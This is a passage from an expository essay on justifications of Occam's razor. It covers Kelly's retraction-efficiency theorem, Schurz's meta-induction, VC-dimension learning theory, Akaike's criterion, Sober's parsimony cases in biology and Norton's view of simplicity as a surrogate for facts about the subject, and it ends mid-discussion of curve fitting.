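A physicist with flat data names only terms whose effects she has seen, so she says that the law is constant. Her colleague guesses from the same data that there is a slope. The instruments improve, and the data stay flat. If the law is constant, a method that converges to the truth must eventually make him retract the slope. But his data are still inexact, so a tiny slope remains possible. If a slope now appears, he must retract a second time, while the physicist retracts for the first time. Each further term can then force both of them to retract once more.

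| Terms in the true law | Physicist's retractions in the worst case | Colleague's retractions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 0 | at least 1 |
| Constant and x | 1 | at least 2 |
| Constant, x and x² | 2 | at least 3 |

Kelly describes nature as forcing these retractions, but the argument relies only on the fact that, for every convergent method that guesses ahead, some possible sequence of data would produce them.

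The colleague may be lucky. If the slope appears the day after he guesses it, he never retracts and the physicist retracts once. Kelly therefore compares worst cases. A polynomial may have any number of terms, so any convergent method may have to retract any number of times, and Kelly can't take the worst case over all polynomials. He groups the possible laws by how many effects have yet to appear and compares the methods' worst cases within each group.

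His theorem concerns methods that converge when the total number of effects is finite. Such a method is efficient if and only if it follows two rules. First, the only set of terms it may give as its answer is the set whose effects have appeared, though it may also give no answer. Second, once it has given that set, it must keep giving it until a new effect appears. A method is efficient if, in every group, its worst case is at least as good as that of any convergent method that has given the same answers so far. If a method breaks either rule, then at some stage an alternative has a better worst case in every group. In groups where effects have yet to appear, the number of false answers has no upper limit for any method, because an effect may be delayed indefinitely, so the comparison depends on retractions.

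Kelly's earlier paper uses a story to explain how the same advice can help whatever the truth is. A driver lost in a small town asks a resident the way home. The resident sends every stranger to the same highway entrance, without knowing where any of them lives. A driver who ignores the advice ends up on a mountain track, turns round, and takes the highway anyway. The advice helps even drivers whose homes lie in the opposite direction from the entrance. Likewise, the physicist's rule doesn't assume that the law has few terms.

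Kelly's work also repairs part of Popper's account. Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, call one hypothesis simpler than another if it is more falsifiable and the two are incompatible. For example, if the law is constant, the claim that it has a slope is false, but no data will ever refute it. Requiring incompatibility excludes the case of the planets and the swans, because a conjunction is compatible with each of its parts.

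### What the theorem takes for granted

Kelly points out that the theorem would not hold if he compared average retractions instead of worst cases. Suppose someone is asking whether an effect exists. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, a 60% chance that it exists and will appear within a year, and a 10% chance that it will appear later. If she says at once that it exists, and gives up after a year without seeing it, she retracts once if there is no effect and twice if it appears late. She averages 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 retractions. If she instead waits to see the effect before believing in it, she retracts once if it appears, whether early or late, and averages 0.7, so guessing ahead is better. With the first two probabilities swapped, guessing ahead averages 0.8 retractions and waiting averages 0.4. Kelly shows that waiting beats every such guess only if the simple answer has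 a probability of at least one half, and he accepts that assuming this would beg the question.

The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer simplicity only if one wants to limit the worst case. A commenter in the forum discussion *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* objects that the rules of the problem seem designed to make this version of Occam's razor come out best. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, is more sympathetic. In his notes *Occam's Razor* (2016), he says Kelly's is nearly the only defence he knows that neither begs the question nor changes the subject. He finds its definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, but expects Kelly and his collaborators can solve this problem.

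The results also depend on which sequences of data are possible. Suppose that every emerald found so far is green, and a jeweller knows that one of three things will happen: emeralds found from 2050 onward will stay green, or they will be blue, or they will be blue for some unknown period and then green again. If she begins with "all emeralds are green", she may have to switch to "blue from 2050" and then switch again. If she begins with "blue from 2050", she will have to switch at most once. Minimising retractions then favours predicting a change of colour over predicting none. Kelly accepts that simplicity depends on the structure of the problem and defines it accordingly. His argument therefore supports the ordinary preference for simple laws only in problems where simplicity as he defines it agrees with simplicity in the ordinary sense.

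### Whether efficiency supports predictions

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that Kelly's theorem gives people no reason for confidence in what a simple theory predicts. Engineers use the accepted theory of aerodynamics to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly, but a more complex theory could fit all the evidence so far and predict that the same aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. According to Kelly's theorem, scientists should keep the accepted theory because this limits their retractions in the long run. Passengers need a reason to think the aircraft will stay up tomorrow, and Fitzpatrick argues that the theorem gives no more reason to trust the accepted theory's prediction than that of a theory chosen at random from all those that fit the evidence. Salmon had made the same complaint about Popper's notion of corroboration.

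Kelly argues that retractions matter because they measure how directly a method reaches the truth, and that a scientist who never commits herself to a theory will never reach it. Fitzpatrick is willing to grant that this reason is connected with truth, but he objects that it concerns the eventual result of a strategy, whereas people have to act on predictions now.

Kelly had already conceded much of this in 2007, when he wrote that no a priori argument could show that simplicity points to the truth immediately, because the truth may depend on effects that nobody has yet detected. Fitzpatrick considers how Kelly might build on this concession by replying that every attempt to justify confidence in predictions has failed to answer Hume, so we should settle for efficiency. Fitzpatrick answers that prediction is too central to science for us to settle. He also considers whether Kelly could allow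 scientists to assign probabilities to theories, so long as this helps them converge efficiently. But those probabilities would still serve the goal of reaching the truth eventually, and would give people no better reason to rely on a theory's predictions now.

Fitzpatrick is right about the predictions, but his objection doesn't undermine Kelly's theorem as advice about how to conduct an inquiry. At least for people who share Kelly's aims, the theorem gives a reason for choosing simple laws that isn't a fact about human psychology, though it doesn't supply the grounds for belief that Wittgenstein thought were missing.

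### Effects in random data

In Kelly's problem, observing an effect proves the simpler law false. Random data rarely prove a hypothesis false, since even a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) therefore require a low chance of error instead of certainty. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, for any limit above zero, some method keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it below that limit at every sample size, while the chance of rightly accepting it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

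In this sense, one can verify that a coin is biased but not that it is exactly fair. Coins whose chance of heads is 0.5 + 1/2ⁿ come as close to fair as one likes, and no sample of fixed size can reliably distinguish all of them from a fair one. Genin and Kelly prove, under fairly weak conditions, that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when no rival probabilities come arbitrarily close to those it allows. A bias, like a hidden term in a polynomial, may therefore take an arbitrarily large sample to detect. Genin and Kelly expected the argument for Occam's razor to carry over to such problems, but did not prove this. *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, by Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, extends the efficiency theorem to methods that choose their answers partly at random.

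In statistics, a method retracts when it would probably give one answer at one sample size and a different answer at a larger one. Kelly's 2005 paper illustrates this with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises parameters. Suppose two quantities have true averages of 0.05 and 0.005, and we want to know which differ from zero. With about 200 observations, the criterion usually selects neither. With about 30,000 it selects only the larger, and with several million it selects both, so it retracts twice. Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* describes related work on "progressive" tests, for which collecting more data never greatly reduces the chance of a correct answer. It also gives general conditions under which such tests exist.

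### Schurz's meta-induction

With Reichenbach's rule, people can find out how often a coin lands heads, but they would predict individual tosses much less accurately than a clairvoyant who always called them correctly. Reichenbach replied that people would have to use induction to test the clairvoyant. The Austrian philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this idea into a method he calls meta-induction, which applies induction to the records of predictors.

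In each round, a meta-inductivist hears the predictions of everyone in some finite group. She gives each predictor a weight equal to the amount by which its average score so far exceeds her own, ignores those that are not ahead of her, and predicts the weighted average of the rest. Scores run from 0 to 1 and must fall with distance from the truth in such a way that an average of several predictions never scores worse than those predictions score on average. With m predictors and n rounds, her own average score then satisfies

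best predictor's average score − her average score ≤ √(m/n)

With ten predictors, she is at most 0.1 behind the best of them after 1,000 rounds, and at most 0.01 behind after 100,000. These bounds hold for every possible sequence of events, so they don't depend on nature being uniform. Putnam's argument doesn't undermine them, because she claims to match only the methods in her group, not every computable method. If all of those methods predict badly, she will too, so the guarantee is conditional, as Reichenbach's was, but it also limits how far behind she can be at any stage.

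Schurz adds that scientists who project past regularities have so far predicted better than clairvoyants, and that a meta-inductivist should therefore rely on the scientists. One could defend simplicity in the same way if the scientists who choose simple laws have the best record. But in the three-point case, someone who uses the line and someone who uses the cubic have both been right three times. Their records give the meta-inductivist no reason to favour either, and if she weights them equally, she will predict 7 at x = 4, halfway between their predictions of 4 and 10.

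If the value turns out to be 4, the cubic loses weight, but infinitely many other curves still have perfect records. She can't admit them all, because the theorem guarantees nothing when there are at least as many predictors as rounds. She could admit only the curves that someone would seriously propose, or use a version of the method that gives simpler curves more weight at the start. Either way, she has to decide how to treat complex curves before she can apply the theorem.

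## The statistical case: simplicity as protection against overfitting

Statisticians have a practical reason to distrust complex curves. Measurements contain accidents, such as an odd specimen or a slip of the hand, and a curve that can bend anywhere will overfit, meaning that it fits the accidents too. It then predicts new cases badly, because they contain different accidents.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of measuring the force needed to pull objects of various weights over a rough surface. The points lie almost on a straight line. A physicist would choose the line over a wiggly curve that passes through every point, reasoning that points don't fall so close to a line by chance.

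Statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s, gives conditions under which a good fit to observed cases is a reliable sign of good predictions. Many textbooks present these conditions as a defence of Occam's razor.

### Training error and true error

The theory's basic problem is to sort cases into two groups. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) imagine a shopper who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. The mangoes she has already tried are her training data. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other, and a hypothesis labels every point good or bad. Curve fitting can take this form too, if we treat a curve as separating the points above it from those below.

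A hypothesis's training error is the proportion of training mangoes it labels wrongly. Its true error is the probability that it labels a new mango wrongly. The shopper can calculate the training error, but she wants a low true error, so she needs to know how much the two may differ.

The theory assumes that her training mangoes and all future mangoes are independent draws from one unchanging probability distribution. It assumes nothing else about that distribution, so even mangoes with the same colour and softness may differ in quality. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think independence is a safe assumption for handwritten digits collected from many writers, but that it fails badly in drug discovery, where chemists test only compounds they have carefully selected.

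Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, so the theory cannot answer Hume without assuming some of what he questioned. But uniformity alone does not select one curve from the many that fit, or one hypothesis about mangoes, so the theory can still help if it shows that people who prefer simplicity predict better in a world that is uniform in this sense.

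### Choosing among many hypotheses

Suppose the shopper picks a single hypothesis before she buys any mangoes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its two errors differ by more than ε on m mangoes is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With 1,000 mangoes and an ε of 0.073, the bound is about 0.00005.

In practice, the shopper looks at the data first and then picks the hypothesis that fits best, which may fit only by luck. Suppose she has tried ten mangoes and has 1,000 hypotheses, each of which labels mangoes as if by tossing a coin. Each hypothesis has one chance in 1,024 of labelling all ten correctly, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. A hypothesis that does so has a training error of zero but a true error of one half.

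She therefore needs a limit that holds for every hypothesis on her list at once. With k hypotheses, the chance that at least one of them misleads her is at most k times the chance for one. If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list satisfies

gap ≤ √[(ln k + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.073 for 1,000 hypotheses and 0.094 for a million, so making her list a thousand times longer raises the limit by less than a third.

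The formula depends on the number of hypotheses, not on how complicated each one is. A thousand equations that each fill a page have the same limit as a thousand short ones, and a lower limit than a million short ones. The limit holds as long as the shopper draws up the list before she sees the data.

### The "Occam's Razor" theorem

In 1987 the computer scientist Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published a theorem in their paper "Occam's Razor". They claimed that the razor produces hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). They measured simplicity by description length and assumed that some available hypothesis makes no errors.

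The argument depends mainly on the small number of short descriptions. There are fewer than 2²¹ strings of at most 20 bits, so at most about 2.1 million hypotheses have descriptions that short. A hypothesis with a true error above 0.1 has a chance of at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about seven in ten billion, of fitting 200 cases perfectly. The chance that any such hypothesis among the 2.1 million fits all 200 cases is therefore at most about 0.0015. So anyone who finds a short description that fits that many cases has good reason to expect it to predict well.

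However, the calculation uses short descriptions only because there are few of them. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann made this objection in 2020 by proving a parallel result for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small class of hypotheses with long descriptions. Suppose someone lists two million hypotheses in advance, each taking at least a million bits to describe. If one of them fits 200 cases perfectly, the same arithmetic gives the same assurance. The theorem therefore supports choosing from a small class of hypotheses, rather than choosing short ones as its title suggests. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had noticed this about similar results in 1978, writing that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis".

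Description length does at least give people a convenient way to make a short list, since nobody has an obvious way to pick two million hypotheses out of all those that take a million bits. But this makes simplicity only a way to organize hypotheses, and any other way chosen beforehand would work as well.

Another version of the theorem seems to favour simple hypotheses individually. Each hypothesis h gets a weight w(h) before anyone sees the data, the weights add up to at most 1, and −ln w(h) replaces ln k in the formula. If a hypothesis described in ℓ bits gets a weight of 2⁻ℓ, then with the same m and δ the gap is at most 0.073 for a 10-bit hypothesis and 0.19 for a 100-bit one. The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) presents this as a formal justification of Occam's razor. But as *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg,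 2026) points out, the textbook immediately qualifies the claim and concludes that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". Someone else could give the 100-bit hypothesis a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ in advance, and its gap would then be at most 0.073.

### Capacity and the fundamental theorem

Counting hypotheses doesn't work for infinite classes. If the shopper draws a straight line across the square and calls every mango on one side good, she has infinitely many lines to choose from, and ln k is infinite. But many of these lines label her mangoes the same way. The Russian mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis therefore counted the different ways a class can label a finite set of points.

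Three points that do not lie on one line can be labeled good or bad in eight ways, and half-planes, the regions on one side of a line, can produce all eight. A line that misses the triangle formed by the points gives all three the same label, which covers two of the labelings. A line that cuts off one corner gives that point a different label from the other two. With three corners and two choices of good side, this covers the remaining six.

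Straight lines cannot separate four points under every labelling, however the points are arranged. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line can separate it from the other three. Otherwise the points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. If one pair of opposite corners is labelled good and the other pair bad, no line can separate the pairs, because the point where the diagonals cross would have to be on both sides of the line.

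The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For half-planes it is 3. A class that can do this for arbitrarily large sets, such as the class of all polynomial curves, has infinite VC dimension.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's central result, from 1971, now goes by the name of the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. It concerns whether a large enough sample will, with high probability, bring the training errors of all the hypotheses in a class close to their true errors, whatever the distribution. This happens if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. For a class of VC dimension d, the limit on the gap is

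a constant × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / m]

so a more flexible class needs more data for the same assurance.

A class with infinite capacity can label some set of 2,000 points in every possible way. Suppose these points are all equally likely to occur and we observe 1,000 cases. At least 1,000 points remain unobserved, and for every possible labelling of them, the class contains a hypothesis that gives that labelling and fits the observed cases perfectly. A perfect fit therefore gives us no information about the unobserved points, just as fitting three points gives us none about a fourth if every curve is allowed.

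The one-parameter waves y = sin(bx) also have infinite VC dimension. A wave labels a point good if it is above zero there and bad if it is below. With points at x = 0.1 and x = 0.01, setting b to π makes both good. Adding 10π to b makes the first point bad, adding 100π makes the second bad, and adding both makes both bad. A third point at 0.001 works the same way with 1,000π, and we can continue for as many points as we like.

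Conversely, a class with many parameters can have a low VC dimension. Suppose every point lies within D of the centre, and we count only flat boundaries that stay at least γ from every point they separate. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), gives Vapnik's result that the VC dimension is then (D/γ)², however many features each point has. If D is ten times γ, the VC dimension is 100, even with a million features and therefore about a million parameters.

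Vapnik took Occam's razor to recommend the fewest parameters, and concluded that it was "misleading and perhaps should be discarded" in this field. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni were also cautious, writing that the theory recommends trading fit against "something else". Sterkenburg nevertheless thinks that capacity is a reasonable sense of simplicity, because a low-capacity class covers fewer possible patterns. He also argues that capacity is more robust than measures of a single hypothesis's simplicity, because redescribing the hypotheses in a class doesn't change which labellings they produce.

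He seems right that the word fits, but this kind of simplicity belongs to a class of hypotheses and not to any hypothesis in it. A class that contains one hypothesis has a VC dimension of 0, whether that hypothesis is a straight line or a hundredth-degree polynomial. A handful of very irregular curves also makes a simple class. In the ordinary case of polynomials, simple classes and simple curves go together, because raising the degree allows more curves and more complicated ones. That may explain why preferring simple curves often works, though the theorem depends only on the capacity of the class.

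### An argument from means to ends

Sterkenburg uses the fundamental theorem to defend a preference for simple classes. The theorem provides two guarantees, both of which hold with high probability. One is that the training error of the chosen hypothesis is close to its true error, so that what you see is what you get. The other is that the hypothesis with the lowest training error is nearly the best in its class. His argument has two premises:

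1. To have these guarantees, one must keep the hypothesis class simple.
2. One should aim to have these guarantees.

It follows that one should try to keep the class of hypotheses simple. This justification is methodological, meaning that it supports following a rule because the rule serves an aim of inquiry. It does not assume that the best hypothesis is simple.

The fundamental theorem establishes premise 1, and its quantitative form shows that the guarantees get stronger as the class gets simpler. Premise 2 is more doubtful. Taken without limit, it would favor a class with a single hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. A guarantee of finding nearly the best hypothesis in a class also doesn't ensure that the best one is good. If good mangoes occupy a ring in the middle of the square, every straight line will misclassify many mangoes, and the shopper will reliably find one of the least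 bad lines. To do better, she must use what she knows about mangoes to choose a class that contains a good hypothesis. No-free-lunch theorems show that no class is adequate for every problem.

Sterkenburg accepts this and presents simplicity as a reason to make assumptions more restrictive, while knowledge of the subject is often a reason to make them less so. People should make their assumptions as restrictive as they honestly can, but if they know very little, those assumptions won't be restrictive enough for the guarantees to be useful. Much of modern machine learning is in this position. Large neural networks often predict well, although their capacity is far too great for these guarantees to explain why.

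The guarantees also apply to the shopper's method, not to the particular hypothesis it selects. They give the probability, before she samples any mangoes, that the method will choose a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the shopper needs a further step to conclude that the hypothesis she has chosen is good. For example, she could reason that either her sample is representative or something very unusual has happened, and dismiss the second possibility. Most people will find that step reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem.

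The guarantees may also be far too cautious, because they hold for every possible distribution, including the one *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes as a malicious adversary's choice. Early experiments showed that people often need much less data than the limits suggest.

Kevin Kelly objects to the whole approach because he wants Occam's razor to help people find true theories, not just make predictions. He points out that people act on their beliefs, which can change the distribution from which they drew their data. If shoppers learn to buy only soft mangoes, sellers may start bruising hard ones. The usual account of overfitting also depends on noise in the data, and Kelly thinks a link between simplicity and truth should not. Sterkenburg accepts that these points limit what statistical learning theory covers. His argument still holds for people who want accurate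 predictions in a stable setting, as in a good deal of medicine, industry and insurance.

### Penalties for capacity and for parameters

Someone who doesn't know enough to choose one simple class can use several classes at once. Structural risk minimisation, a method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1974, begins with a sequence of classes, such as polynomial curves of degree one, two, three and so on. Each class has finite VC dimension, though together they may have infinite VC dimension. The method then selects the hypothesis with the lowest total of

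training error + penalty for the capacity of its class

The penalty is roughly the limit on the gap for that class, plus a small amount because the guarantee now has to cover several classes. Machine-learning researchers use the term "regularisation" for any procedure that gives up some fit in this way.

Suppose we are choosing between half-planes, which have a VC dimension of 3, and a more flexible class with a VC dimension of 50. The best half-plane mislabels 20% of the training cases, and the best flexible hypothesis mislabels 8%. With δ = 0.05 and the unknown constant in the penalty set to 1, the totals are as follows.

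| Training cases | Half-plane: error + penalty | Flexible hypothesis: error + penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 | 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.31 | Half-plane |
| 10,000 | 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 | 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15 | Flexible hypothesis |

The more complex class's better fit could easily be luck with 1,000 cases, but this is unlikely with 10,000, so the method then selects that class over the simpler one.

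Most philosophers who discuss statistics and simplicity have focused on a different penalty, which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s. Akaike's criterion scores families of hypotheses with adjustable parameters. A family's score is the natural logarithm of the highest probability that any of its members gives the data, minus k, the number of parameters. The criterion selects the family with the highest score.

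Akaike subtracted k because fitting a parameter makes a family look better than it is. On average, the fitted value matches the old data better than the true value does by about half a unit of log-probability per parameter, and matches new data worse by about another half. Subtracting one unit for each parameter corrects for both, at least for large samples and well-behaved families. The sine waves are not well behaved. They can match almost any data, but Akaike's penalty for them would be only one unit.

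Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The hypothesis that the coin is fair has no adjustable parameters, and the observed sequence has a log-probability of −69.3 under it. The family of hypotheses that allows any bias has one adjustable parameter, and under its best-fitting member, a 60% chance of heads, the log-probability is −67.3. Akaike's criterion subtracts 1 for each parameter, so it favours the biased family, by −68.3 to −69.3. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, according to the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For 100 tosses that is 2.3, so the biased family scores −69.6, slightly worse than the fair coin.

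In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's criterion to explain when simpler theories will predict more accurately. Both have responded to the disagreement between Akaike's criterion and the Bayesian one by saying that the two serve different purposes. Akaike's may be best for making accurate predictions, and the Bayesian one for finding the hypothesis most likely to be true. Forster thinks scientists usually care more about accurate prediction.

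This distinction helps explain how a false but simple family can be useful. If the true law is a cubic, fitting a cubic to six noisy measurements requires estimating four constants from little information, and the resulting curve may be far off. A straight line has only two constants to estimate and can easily predict better. Forster and Sober can therefore recommend straight lines without claiming, as Jeffreys did and Popper disputed, that they are more probable than cubics. But their defence has a limited range. Sterkenburg describes a consensus that Akaike's criterion does not explain choices such as preferring Copernicus's planetary system to Ptolemy's.

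### Whether the penalty assumes a simple world

In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg extends his argument from simple classes to penalties for complexity. People often need to use a complex class, but they should still want the two guarantees, in the weaker form that structural risk minimisation provides. To have them, they must trade some fit for simplicity, so they ought to do so.

He admits that he hasn't fully proved that the trade is necessary, but he does prove that minimising training error alone fails for any class of infinite VC dimension. In his proof, one third of the labels are wrong on average, and a method that fits the data as closely as possible copies the wrong labels along with the right ones. However large the sample, there is a distribution for which this makes the method noticeably worse than a hypothesis it could have chosen. But some third method might provide the guarantees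 without a penalty. One candidate is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data to test hypotheses chosen from the rest.

Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco raised a different difficulty in 2022. They considered a simple class of hypotheses and a complex one, and compared a method that penalises the complex class with a method that treats both alike. They calculated how much data would be enough for each method to pick a hypothesis from the correct class. The method with the penalty needed less data than the other if the data came from the simple class, but more if they came from the complex class. This suggests that the penalty helps only when the truth lies in the simple class, so anyone who uses it is betting that it does.

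Sterkenburg replies first that these figures are worst-case limits, so they don't show that the penalty actually slows learning in a complex world. His main reply is that the bet is a very good one. Imagine 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Someone could ignore the divisions and minimise training error over the largest class, or could use the penalty. With 10,000 training cases, δ = 0.05 and the constant again set to 1, the two methods have these limits on error:

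| VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the best hypothesis | Limit with the penalty | Limit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| 25 | 0.057 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.101 |

The penalty improves the limit if the best hypothesis first appears in any of the first 95 classes. If it first appears in one of the last five, the limit gets worse by about 2% at most. (The same paper illustrates the point with straight-line separators as well, and gives them a VC dimension of 4 instead of 3, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

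A small loss doesn't help much if the limit was already too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg therefore adds that people can judge roughly how well the penalised method has worked from its result. If it selects a hypothesis from an early class, that hypothesis's training error is a good guide to its true error, so a low training error is a reason to use the hypothesis and a high one is a reason to start again with different classes. If the method selects from a late class despite the penalty, that is a sign that the classes didn't suit the problem.

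This answers the charge that the penalty makes sense only for people who already believe the world is simple. Someone who is quite unsure where the best hypothesis lies can still prefer a large possible gain to a small possible loss. But they have to decide which classes come early, and the theory provides no guidance on that choice. The table would look the same if the first 25 classes contained only bizarre curves and the straight lines came last, provided the VC dimensions were unchanged. Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees cannot support general advice such as preferring straight lines to quadratics.

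Forster and Sober found a related problem in their own use of Akaike's criterion. After seeing the data, someone can take a complicated polynomial that fits the data perfectly and call it a family with one member. The family has no adjustable parameters, so the criterion doesn't penalise it. Structural risk minimisation has the same problem, because the VC dimension of a one-member class is 0. Sterkenburg replies that the guarantees apply only to classes chosen before seeing the data. This solves the problem, but it makes the defence depend on when someone thought of a hypothesis rather than on what the hypothesis is like.

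Gregor Mendel, for example, crossed peas that differed in seven traits and found that the dominant form outnumbered the recessive one by 2.98 to 1 on average. He took the true ratio to be 3 to 1. Akaike's criterion can explain why he might prefer a fixed ratio to an adjustable one. But 2.98 to 1 is just as fixed and fits his average slightly better, so if he had named both ratios before counting any peas, the penalty would have given him no reason to choose the round number. Likewise, someone who had named the cubic through the three points before making any measurements would have the same guarantee as someone who had named the line y = x.

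## The view that simplicity stands in for facts about the subject studied

Anyone who fits curves has to decide which ones to try first, and statistical learning theory gives no reason to begin with straight lines. The philosophers of science Elliott Sober and John Norton think the reason has to come from knowledge of the subject. They hold that when a scientist is right to prefer the simplest hypothesis, she is relying on facts about the subject that she and her colleagues know but leave unstated.

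Norton (2021), in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, gives the example of bird tracks on a beach. A single line of prints, alternately left and right, might come from one bird, or from two one-legged birds, the second hopping behind the first and landing in exactly the right places. People conclude that there was one bird, and they may say that this is the simplest explanation. Further along, where many tracks cross, the explanation with the fewest birds is a single bird that kept taking off and landing again, but people conclude that there was a flock. Their knowledge that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common explains both conclusions, while a rule to posit as few birds as possible explains only the first.

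Norton argues against the general principle that the simpler of two adequate hypotheses is more likely to be true. He accepts that scientists may test simple hypotheses first to save time, as Popper and Kelly advised, and that this is good advice even if the world is complicated. Sterkenburg's argument for simple hypothesis classes doesn't depend on facts about a particular subject either, beyond the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

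### Sober's two biological cases

Sober (1990) points out in *Let's razor Ockham's razor* that under Bayes' rule, parsimony can matter only if it affects the hypotheses' priors or likelihoods. He argues that whether it does is always a question of fact, and he gives one biological example for priors and one for likelihoods.

The first example concerns prior probabilities. When wolves attack, musk oxen form a ring with the adult males on the outside. One possible explanation is that groups that did this survived better than groups that didn't. In 1966 the biologist George Williams proposed instead that each animal does what is best for itself. Faced with a predator the size of a wolf, a large animal does best to stand its ground and a small one to run, so the males stay put while the females and young flee to the middle. Williams preferred this explanation because it was more parsimonious.

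Both explanations would account for the musk oxen's ring, so Williams needed a reason to give his own a higher prior. Sober finds one in how natural selection works. A trait that helps the group but harms the animal that has it tends to disappear within each group. It can spread only if groups differ enough from one another and start new groups quickly enough, and Williams thought few species meet these conditions. If biologists found that musk oxen meet them, his argument would fail, even though his explanation would be as simple as before.

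Sober's other example concerns likelihoods. Pigeons and sparrows have wings and iguanas do not. Biologists assume that the common ancestor of all three had no wings. If pigeons and sparrows are the closest relatives, wings need to have evolved only once, in an ancestor those two share. If sparrows and iguanas are the closest relatives, there must have been at least two changes. Biologists who follow the rule of cladistic parsimony choose the tree that requires the fewest changes, so here they group pigeons with sparrows. Not every similarity counts as evidence under this rule. Snakes and crocodiles both lack wings and robins have them, but one change is enough to explain this whether crocodiles are closer to snakes or to robins.

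We can't calculate how probable the evidence is on a given tree without assuming how often features change. Suppose that along every branch of the tree there is a 10% chance that wings appear if they were absent, or disappear if they were present. The probability that pigeons and sparrows end up with wings and iguanas without them is then 0.081 if pigeons and sparrows are the closest pair, and 0.009 if sparrows and iguanas are. The evidence favours the parsimonious tree by nine to one. If the chance of change is 50%, both probabilities are 0.125, and the evidence favours neither tree.

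### When the tree with fewest changes is wrong

The rule can also favour the wrong tree. Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods will be Positively Misleading*, worked out when this happens for trees of three and four species. It happens essentially when the same change occurs separately in two lineages more often than a single change occurs in an ancestor shared by two species.

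For example, suppose that species B and C are the closest relatives, but that features change quickly in the lineages leading to A and B. Each feature has a 30% chance of changing on each of those two branches. It has a 1% chance of changing on the branch to C, and the same chance on the short branch from the common ancestor of all three to the ancestor that B and C share. A biologist examines 1,000 features, all absent in the common ancestor. On average, A and B alone will share about 88 of them, B and C alone about 7, and A and C alone about 3. The tree that requires the fewest changes therefore wrongly puts A with B. With 10,000 features the averages are about 880, 70 and 30, so collecting more data makes it more likely that the biologist will choose the wrong tree.

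Someone who knew these rates of change could avoid the mistake. She would calculate that a feature shared by A and B favours grouping them by only about 1.05 to 1, because the two lineages often acquire features independently. A feature shared by B and C favours the true tree by about 3.3 to 1.

Sober (2004), in *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood*, argues that cladistic parsimony doesn't assume that evolutionary change is rare. He counts something as an assumption of the method only if it has to be true for the method to rank trees in the same order as their likelihoods do. Felsenstein had shown that the rankings agree when change is rare enough. But rarity isn't necessary, because in 1997 Tuffley and Steel proved that the rankings also agree under a model in which each feature may change at its own rate on each branch, and change may be common. Agreement doesn't guarantee the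 right tree, since both methods can settle on a false one under this model.

Sober therefore takes a more moderate position in his later work. According to a review of his book *Ockham's Razors*, he holds that arguments from parsimony need not assume that the world is simple, but always depend on empirical assumptions that vary with the context. The musk ox argument depends on how animals form groups, and the argument about wings depends on how often features change. Sober sees no reason to expect a single justification for both, and compares them to a good general and a good flute player, who need not be good for the same reason.

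### Norton's analysis of curve fitting

Norton (2021) makes a similar claim about all induction. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that no rule of induction holds everywhere, and that some fact about its subject justifies an induction. For instance, people are right to expect the next sample of gold to melt at the same temperature as earlier ones, because samples of an element share an atomic structure that largely determines the melting point. The same inference about wax would be poor, because "wax" names many different mixtures.

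In ordinary curve fitting, a scientist tries a constant, then a straight line, then a quadratic, and stops when the fit is good enough. This procedure looks like an application of Occam's razor. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, Norton argues that the procedure leads to the true curve only when several facts hold.

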